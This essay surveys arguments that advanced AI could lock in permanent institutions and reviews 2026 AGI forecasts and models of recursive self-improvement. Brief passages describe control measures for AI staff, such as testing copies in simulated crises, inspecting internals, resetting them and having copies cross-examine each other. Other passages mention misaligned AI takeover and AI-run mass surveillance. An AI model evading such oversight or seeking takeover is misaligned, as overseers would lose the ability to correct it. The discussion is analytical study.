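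The institution would also need staff who act on its goals. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue a chosen goal (the alignment problem), but they think a stable institution needs to solve only an easier version. It could rely on human-level AI and tolerate small differences in values. Loyal systems could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban disloyal competitors. It could test copies of its AI systems in simulated crises, inspect their internal computations and often reset them to a version it had already tested. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to take over rather than human politics to continue as usual.

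Natural disasters seem a minor threat by comparison. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for natural events that end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving natural events for a million years. An AI-run institution should do better, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten people mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, while computers could run on nuclear power.

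That leaves human and AI rivals. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could then assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times the world's output. But computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. If that trend continued, the cost would fall to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion a year after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, provided it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from leaving to settle space.

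The need for surveillance fits the link between control and observation in control theory. It also makes the argument depend heavily on dominance, because a government that can't inspect its rivals' laboratories can't rule out a surprise from them.

### Persistent path-dependence

In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument to a world without a single ruler. His essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) responds to the view that the effects of today's actions will eventually fade unless humanity goes extinct. An effect shows persistent path-dependence if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the future's expected value.

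Two countries could sign a treaty and have AI systems on both sides enforce it indefinitely. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one first could keep it. A government's values might survive a change of rulers, because future governments may be able to design the AI systems, and perhaps the children, that succeed them. In line with Ashby's law, a dictator would not need to watch citizens who had all been designed to approve of the regime.

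MacAskill also argues that a government could reach "lock-in escape velocity". If its leaders are very likely to stay in power for 10 years, they can use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Whether such a government lasts forever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls:

S(t) = exp(−∫ h(s) ds)

Here S(t) is the chance that the government is still in power at time t, h(s) is its risk of losing power per unit of time at an earlier moment s, and the integral runs from 0 to t. The government has some chance of lasting forever only if the integral stays finite as t grows.

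A government that doubles the length of each secure period will still fall eventually if its risk of falling in each period stays the same. Suppose that risk is 10%, and the periods last 10, 20, 40 years and so on. The government's chance of surviving 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years, is 17%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. If the risk also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. MacAskill's description fits both cases, so escape velocity requires more than the ability to plan further ahead each time. Even with a constant risk, however, the government would have a fair chance of lasting several hundred times longer than any state in history.

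### Extinction as the limiting case

Human extinction would narrow the range of human futures completely. The human population at every later date would be predictable, because it would be zero, and no one would be left to make choices. Finnveden and colleagues count extinction as a lock-in event.

Extinction would leave the future of this part of the universe more open. MacAskill thinks there is a better than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle the region at around 50%. If both chances are exactly 50%, there is a 75% chance that another civilisation replaces humanity. That leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether the region ends up occupied, and much more about who occupies it and what they do.

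MacAskill questions the claim that only extinction has lasting effects. If humans die out because AI takes over, the AI systems will probably build a civilisation of their own. People who consider that outcome worse than survival are therefore already judging one kind of civilisation against another. MacAskill argues that they have no strong reason to rule out similar judgements about, say, whether the United States or China becomes dominant.

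### Reasons to doubt that values would last

One objection is that an AI system has to learn about a changing world to remain competent, and what it learns may change its values, as happens with people. Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could restart its original AI judges for each important decision, brief several copies differently and have them debate the answer. Less-informed copies could question better-informed ones to check whether they had abandoned a rule. If an argument kept corrupting the judges, the institution could stop showing it to them, or even halt philosophy and technological progress.

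Even perfectly loyal judges have to interpret their instructions. The founders might tell an institution to preserve democracy without considering whether a digital mind that copies itself a million times gets a million votes. The judges' ruling could depend on the order in which they hear the facts. Finnveden and colleagues say their procedure would greatly reduce this arbitrariness but might not remove all of it. An institution could therefore preserve its founding text forever while outsiders remained quite uncertain about what policies would result.

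They also concede that every institution that takes philosophy seriously might eventually reach the same conclusions. In that case, such institutions could not stabilise many different values, and the range of possible far futures would be even narrower, because early events would affect the far future less.

A second objection is that history has been in constant flux. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always ends up in one slot. Friction slows the wheel, so the comparison works only if something similar slows social change. His candidate is technological maturity, the point at which people have invented every major technology. But if Popper was right that nobody can predict future knowledge, nobody could be sure of having reached that point. An institution could ban research instead, but it might then never develop the means to leave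 Earth before the ageing Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

Rivals may also persist. MacAskill admits that past periods when defence beat attack were temporary, since castles and trenches eventually lost their advantage. Several stable powers could coexist, but each would have to trust that no other was secretly gaining on it. Finnveden and colleagues think alien civilisations are the most likely source of disruption to an otherwise locked-in world, though they expect any contact to be billions of years away.

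Finally, perhaps no one will ever gain this much control. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lasting institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build one. They also note that if a society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance of entering one within a thousand years is 63%. The yearly chance may not stay fixed, but a permanent fall to near zero would itself be a kind of stability.

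They consider their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain that AI staff would stay loyal. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and say their arguments justify a probability of at least 20% that this is feasible. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Nobody has observed an institution last even ten thousand years, so these figures are opinions in Knight's sense.

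### More to choose from

The engineer Eric Drexler emphasises how much more people could do with advanced AI. In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, he contrasts spectators, who estimate the odds of success, with participants, who start from a good outcome and work backwards to what it requires. Drexler argues that nothing else will matter if people cannot steer superintelligent AI, so they should plan for futures in which they can. He calls the options in those futures "largely unexplored". AI could help with problems that look hopeless today, such as proving that software has no exploitable flaws, and abundance might make countries less inclined to fight over resources.

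This is sensible advice for someone making plans. A mountaineer packing for the summit can ignore the days when the weather makes climbing impossible, but can't ignore them when deciding whether to set out. Similarly, Drexler's assumption can't settle whether to deploy an AI system, because that decision may affect whether people can steer the system.

Having more options doesn't necessarily make outcomes more varied. If everyone in a town with a hundred restaurants eats at the same one, their choices vary less than in a town where people split between three. It also matters who has the options, because AI could give a dictator many new ones while leaving everyone else with fewer than before.

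The effects that Drexler and Finnveden et al. describe are nevertheless compatible, because permanent institutions are among the new options. People with AGI might be able to choose a constitution that would last a million years, which no pharaoh could do, and that choice would remove most of the other options.

### Before and after the choice

The law of total variance shows how AI could widen the range of futures and then narrow it. Let V be the value of the world at some distant date, and L the lasting order that takes hold. Then:

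Var(V) = E[Var(V | L)] + Var(E[V | L])

The first term is the average uncertainty that remains once someone knows which order has taken hold. The second measures how far apart the orders' average values are.

Suppose deployment leads to one of two equally likely lasting orders, with average values of 0 and 100 on some scale, and the value of each has a standard deviation of 1. The variance within each order is 1² = 1. The variance between the two orders is 50² = 2,500, because each order's average is 50 away from the overall average. The total variance is 2,501, which gives a standard deviation of about 50. Suppose also that without deployment the future would stay open, with a standard deviation of 20.

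| | Standard deviation before anyone knows the order | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| With deployment | about 50 | 1 |
| Without deployment | 20 | 20 |

Compared with the baseline, deployment makes the range of expected values two and a half times as wide today but one-twentieth as wide later. The same deployment could therefore make the future more uncertain now and still lock it in permanently later.

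This result depends on the values and odds assumed. If the two orders were worth 45 and 55, the standard deviation would be about 5 today, so deployment would narrow the range both before and after the choice. It would also do so if the orders were worth 0 and 100 but one had more than about a 96% chance of winning. The range is therefore wide today in large part because of uncertainty about a powerful system's goals, which was discussed earlier with chess engines.

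In *Better Futures*, MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. One reading, based on the law of total variance, is that events this century account for about a third of the present variance. The standard deviation would fall by only about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

The estimate alone doesn't show that AI narrows the range relative to the baseline. Anyone who revises their probabilities consistently should expect new information, on average, to reduce their variance or leave it unchanged. Some of that reduction would happen in a century without AGI too. MacAskill argues that AGI would make far more of the future depend on what happens soon. To express this in numbers, he would need a second estimate for the same century without AGI.

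### Which range matters for the decision to deploy

Someone deciding whether to deploy the system in the example faces the standard deviation of 50. The figure of 1 applies only after an order has taken hold, when it is too late to choose differently. If the open future is also worth 50 on average, a cautious person would leave the system switched off. If it is worth only 40, someone who cares only about the average would deploy it.

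The 1 matters more to people born afterwards. It protects them if the order is worth 100, but leaves them almost no hope of anything better if the order is worth 0. A group that could pick the order would have a choice between the two, while everyone else would still face a gamble.

Waiting can be valuable if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose more time for research and debate would raise the chance of ending up with the better order from 50% to 70%, but someone else might impose the worse order first. Waiting is still the better choice if the chance of that is below about 29%, because the overall chance of getting the better order then stays above 50%. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI down is about whether the real chance is above or below such a threshold.

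MacAskill favours waiting where possible. He describes a good intermediate state, "viatopia", in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many futures are still open and people make major decisions thoughtfully. He proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, much as Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and replaced them with definitive ones nine years later. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a country or company could turn a brief technological lead into permanent superiority by seizing unclaimed resources in space, which is a reason to delay large-scale extraction. A forum reply, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, calls his arguments "surprisingly robust"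 but says many of the proposed measures might not have the desired effect, or any effect.

These arguments treat open options as a means to better decisions, and on that view some options aren't worth keeping. A permanent, effective ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation would remove a choice that hardly anyone should make and protect many other choices. Jefferson instead held that the earth belongs to the living, so enforcing a law beyond the generation that made it is an act of force, not of right. If he was right, imposing even an excellent constitution for a million years would wrong the later generations bound by it.

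Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise: an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. This would meet much of Jefferson's objection while ruling out change through conquest or coups. But it protects people's choices only if the institution can't also decide what voters want. If a government can design its future citizens, as MacAskill expects will become possible, it could hold free elections forever and know every result in advance.

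## Forecasts of AI progress when AI does part of the research

The argument about permanent institutions assumes a world that already has AGI. Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and AI systems now do some of the research that its arrival depends on. If deploying AI made the future easier to predict, these forecasts should have converged as more capable systems came into use.

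Two reviews from 2026 appear to disagree about whether this has happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) presents four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, and calls all of them plausible. If progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, AI systems will still make frequent errors and need a lot of human help. If it slows, they will be useful assistants. If it continues at its recent pace, they will complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, they will match or surpass people at cognitive work.

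Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the range of estimates has narrowed as optimistic and pessimistic projections converged. They give no figure or source for this, and elsewhere say the timelines they discuss "span months to decades".

### Dates and abilities

Both reviews can be right, because Bengio and colleagues ask what AI will be able to do by a given date, while Sarma and colleagues ask when AI will reach a given level of ability. Suppose that in 2020 one forecaster expected AGI in 2040 and another expected it in 2090. They now expect it in 2030 and 2045, so the range of dates has narrowed from 50 years to 15. But in 2020 neither expected AGI by 2030, and now one of them does, so the range of abilities they expect in 2030 has widened.

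A single forecaster who raises the probability of AGI by 2030 from 5% to 50% becomes less certain about whether it will arrive by then.

Dates also move closer together when everyone's timelines shorten by the same proportion. Sarma and colleagues cite surveys in which AI researchers gave median dates for two similar milestones. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The gap between the two fell from 104 years to 69. But the answers did not converge in proportion, because the expected wait for each milestone became about a third shorter and the longer wait was still nearly four times as long as the shorter one.

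A narrower range is also useful only if the actual result falls inside it. In an experiment from 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on standard tests. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting on other questions) systematically underestimated progress. On a mathematics test, the actual score was higher than almost anything the forecasters had considered likely. Their ranges should have been wider or centred on higher scores.

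### What forecasters expect in 2026

In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on its AI panel gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expect general AI much sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects it sooner still. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Toby Ord, reports Kokotajlo's forecast and Ord's own.

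| Forecaster | What has to exist | Median date | Range with an 80% chance of containing the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it exists before 2100 | not given |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system that meets the site's criteria | October 2032 | not given |
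| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |

Definitions explain some of these differences. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus needs checkable criteria, and that the ones it uses set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. The site's median forecast in July for a "weakly general" system was August 2028. But definitions can't explain why Kokotajlo's median is twenty years earlier than the panel's, because his standard looks about as demanding as theirs.

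Experts have also disagreed about much more precise questions. In 2025 a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30%.

### Disagreement and doubt

The law of total variance also applies to forecasts. Their combined spread depends on how far apart the forecasters' central estimates are and how uncertain each forecaster is. Suppose two forecasters have mean dates of 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. Weighting them equally gives a combined forecast with a standard deviation of about 18 years. If both forecasters moved their mean to 2040 but remained as uncertain as before, the combined standard deviation would fall by only about a sixth, to 15 years.

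There is some evidence that central estimates have converged. According to Ord, Kokotajlo, who is well known for short timelines, has moved his forecast for AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs later since 2023, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI who expects slower progress, has moved his earlier. But individual forecasts still span a wide range of dates. From Kokotajlo's distribution, Ord calculates a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. That forecast is almost as uncertain as one that gives all four periods equal odds, with an entropy of 1.92 bits compared with 2 bits.

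Ord argues that disagreement between well-informed people should make each of them less certain. Someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that almost none of their peers understand the question better than they do. Ord's advice is good for most readers, but less so for someone with evidence that the others lack, such as an employee who has seen unpublished results. One commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* said that taking other people's views into account had widened their own forecast only a bit, partly because those views had already shaped it.

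In August 2026 Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was still 2038, but that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. Anyone who plans only for the median ignores the two possibilities that matter most to Ord, which are having almost no time to prepare and having enough time to found a new field of research. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk.

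None of this shows how AI deployment changed the range of expectations, because nobody can survey forecasters in a world where AI was never deployed. Forecasters also learned a lot over the same years, and new information can narrow a forecast or show that it was too narrow. A more direct approach is to look for a mechanism by which using AI would make AI progress harder to predict.

### How a loop magnifies uncertainty

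One such mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI. Let g be the share of each improvement that returns as further improvement. An improvement of size 1 then leads to another of size g, which leads to one of size g², and so on. If g is below 1, the total is:

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

If researchers know that the gain, g, is between 0.3 and 0.5, the total is between 1.4 and 2, so the highest estimate is 1.4 times the lowest. If they know that g is between 0.7 and 0.9, the total is between 3.3 and 10, and the highest estimate is three times the lowest. To bring that ratio back down to 1.4, they would have to measure g three times as precisely. If g is 1 or more, the total has no limit, although in practice something would eventually stop the growth.

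Having AI do more of the research could therefore widen the range of futures people expect, even if their measurements are as good as before. As with the bank's loop, a gain close to 1 would also magnify shocks, such as a shortage of chips. Some of this uncertainty is epistemic, because companies could measure the present gain much better than they do. But the future gain also depends on decisions nobody has made yet, such as whether to interrupt the loop by pausing training, as OpenAI did in 2026.

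### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close this loop is to sustaining itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or computing power for training. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

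- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5. This means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.
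- The effect of capability on research is the proportion by which research productivity rises when models gain one point on that index.

The last number would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI speeds up engineers to estimate that it has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product, which is the gain of the loop, is then about 0.59. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

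They describe this as a rough calculation, and a different estimate of algorithmic progress can reverse its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues say that studies suggest efficiency triples each year, but that the evidence is consistent with anything from a twofold to a sixfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, a tenfold yearly increase for the whole process of building a model. The table, calculated here for illustration, varies this estimate and keeps their other numbers fixed. The last column shows the factor by which the loop in their model eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency when outside inputs grow steadily.

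| Yearly increase in algorithmic efficiency | Gain | Multiplier, 1 / (1 − gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| 3 times | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 6 times | 0.95 | about 22 |
| 10 times | 1.23 | no limit |

The higher rows may overstate the gain, because research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. If it is, each unit of effort produces less progress than the table assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But no company publishes what it spends on running AI for research, so outsiders can't correct for this.

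The evidence behind the 9% is also weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of about 4 times from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but researchers who write more code don't necessarily make proportionally more discoveries.

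People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Such errors are a serious problem for an estimate built largely on self-reports, and companies also have a commercial interest in reporting large gains. The trial isn't evidence that today's agents slow people down, because the tools it tested are now well out of date.

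Even a real gain in productivity may not speed up progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that if discoveries are getting harder to make, companies may need more automation just to maintain their current pace.

### Bottlenecks and a threshold that is hard to see

The gain can also change as AI improves. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. The total can't fall below 50 units, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining bottleneck.

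Experiments may be one such bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If agents propose a thousand ideas but the company can test only ten, the other 990 are of little use.

A feedback loop could also speed up AI research without changing much else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that improve algorithms from broad abilities that matter to the economy. AI might get very good at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. Expectations about AI research and about ordinary life could then diverge.

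Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a similar threshold and explains why forecasters might not notice when the loop crosses it. His model compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which further research gets harder:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that increase that survives testing and gets into the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. Like a gain, R has a threshold of 1, above which a small improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next.

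In Burtsev's basic model, the overall speed of research has no effect on R. A company that doubles its spending might progress much faster without getting any closer to the threshold, while a slower company might already have crossed it. Growth just above the threshold is so gradual that it looks like ordinary acceleration, so a graph of test scores can't show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

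The time it takes to build a new system also limits how fast the loop can run. However fast the research is, a small advantage can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay before an improvement helps with further research. If R is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the advantage takes at least 1.9 years to double. That would give people some time to respond, unless AI also shortened the delay.

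Burtsev shows that a whole industry can cross the threshold when no single company has, so measuring companies separately could miss the crossing. Suppose that an improvement at either of two companies returns 0.6 of its size to that company and passes 0.5 of its size to the other. Each company's own return is below the threshold of 1, but if both start with an improvement of size 1, each has 1.1 in the next round. Burtsev's numerical scenarios illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts, and no one has measured R for a real company.

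### Economists' forecasts of boom and extinction

In 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of US output per person under different AI scenarios. In one, AI raises growth slightly. In another, AI improves itself without limit and output soars. In a third, AI leads to human extinction and output falls to zero. The economists saw little evidence for giving much weight to either of the last two scenarios.

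Businesses expect something close to the ordinary scenario. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Small probabilities of extreme outcomes can greatly change a forecast's average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that output per person grows by 2% a year for 25 years, a 5% chance that it grows by 10% a year, and a 5% chance that humans go extinct. Output per person would end at 1.6 times its present level, 10.8 times or zero. The average, weighted by probability, is about 2.0 times the present level. This is higher than the 1.6 times that certain growth of 2% would produce, even though the forecast includes a 5% chance of extinction.

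The boom accounts for about 92% of the variance in this example and extinction for only 5%, because zero is much closer to the average than 10.8 is. Judging danger by the variance of output would therefore mean treating the boom as a much greater danger than extinction. To compare these futures sensibly, economists have to decide how much worse extinction is than a lower income, and they can't work that out from output figures.

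### AI as a forecaster

AI systems may eventually forecast AI progress better than people do. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with human forecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.081, and the best language model tested had 0.101. Giving every event a 50% chance would result in an error of 0.25. Newer models have since replaced those in the comparison. Metaculus also runs tournaments that compare AI systems with its users.

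A good record on such questions does not guarantee accuracy about AGI. Most such questions are answered within months, which gives forecasters regular feedback, whereas AGI has never arrived before. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about people. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' predictions.

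AI already helps write the research that people use to form their expectations. Language models drafted most of the review by Sarma and colleagues, who directed and checked the work. They corrected invented references, outdated information and claims that went further than their sources supported. If many forecasters rely on similar models, their estimates could also converge because of shared errors, and this agreement would look like growing knowledge.

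Better forecasts could narrow the range of futures people expect, but people also act on them. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies used the prediction as a shared plan, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Because companies coordinated their investment around the forecast, progress in chips was probably steadier than it would otherwise have been.

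A forecast that AI research is about to accelerate could lead investors to pay for more computing power, which would help the forecast come true. It could also lead a government to restrict training, which would help make it false. If both reacted strongly, a more accurate estimate of how much AI progress currently speeds up further progress could leave the date of AGI as uncertain as before.

Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to estimate what would happen under different policies. A forecaster might give a 20% chance of some disaster because there is a 5% chance if a government acts, a 35% chance if it doesn't, and even odds that it will act. To an outsider, the government's decision is one more source of uncertainty, but the government needs the 5% and the 35%, because the 20% includes a guess about what it will do.
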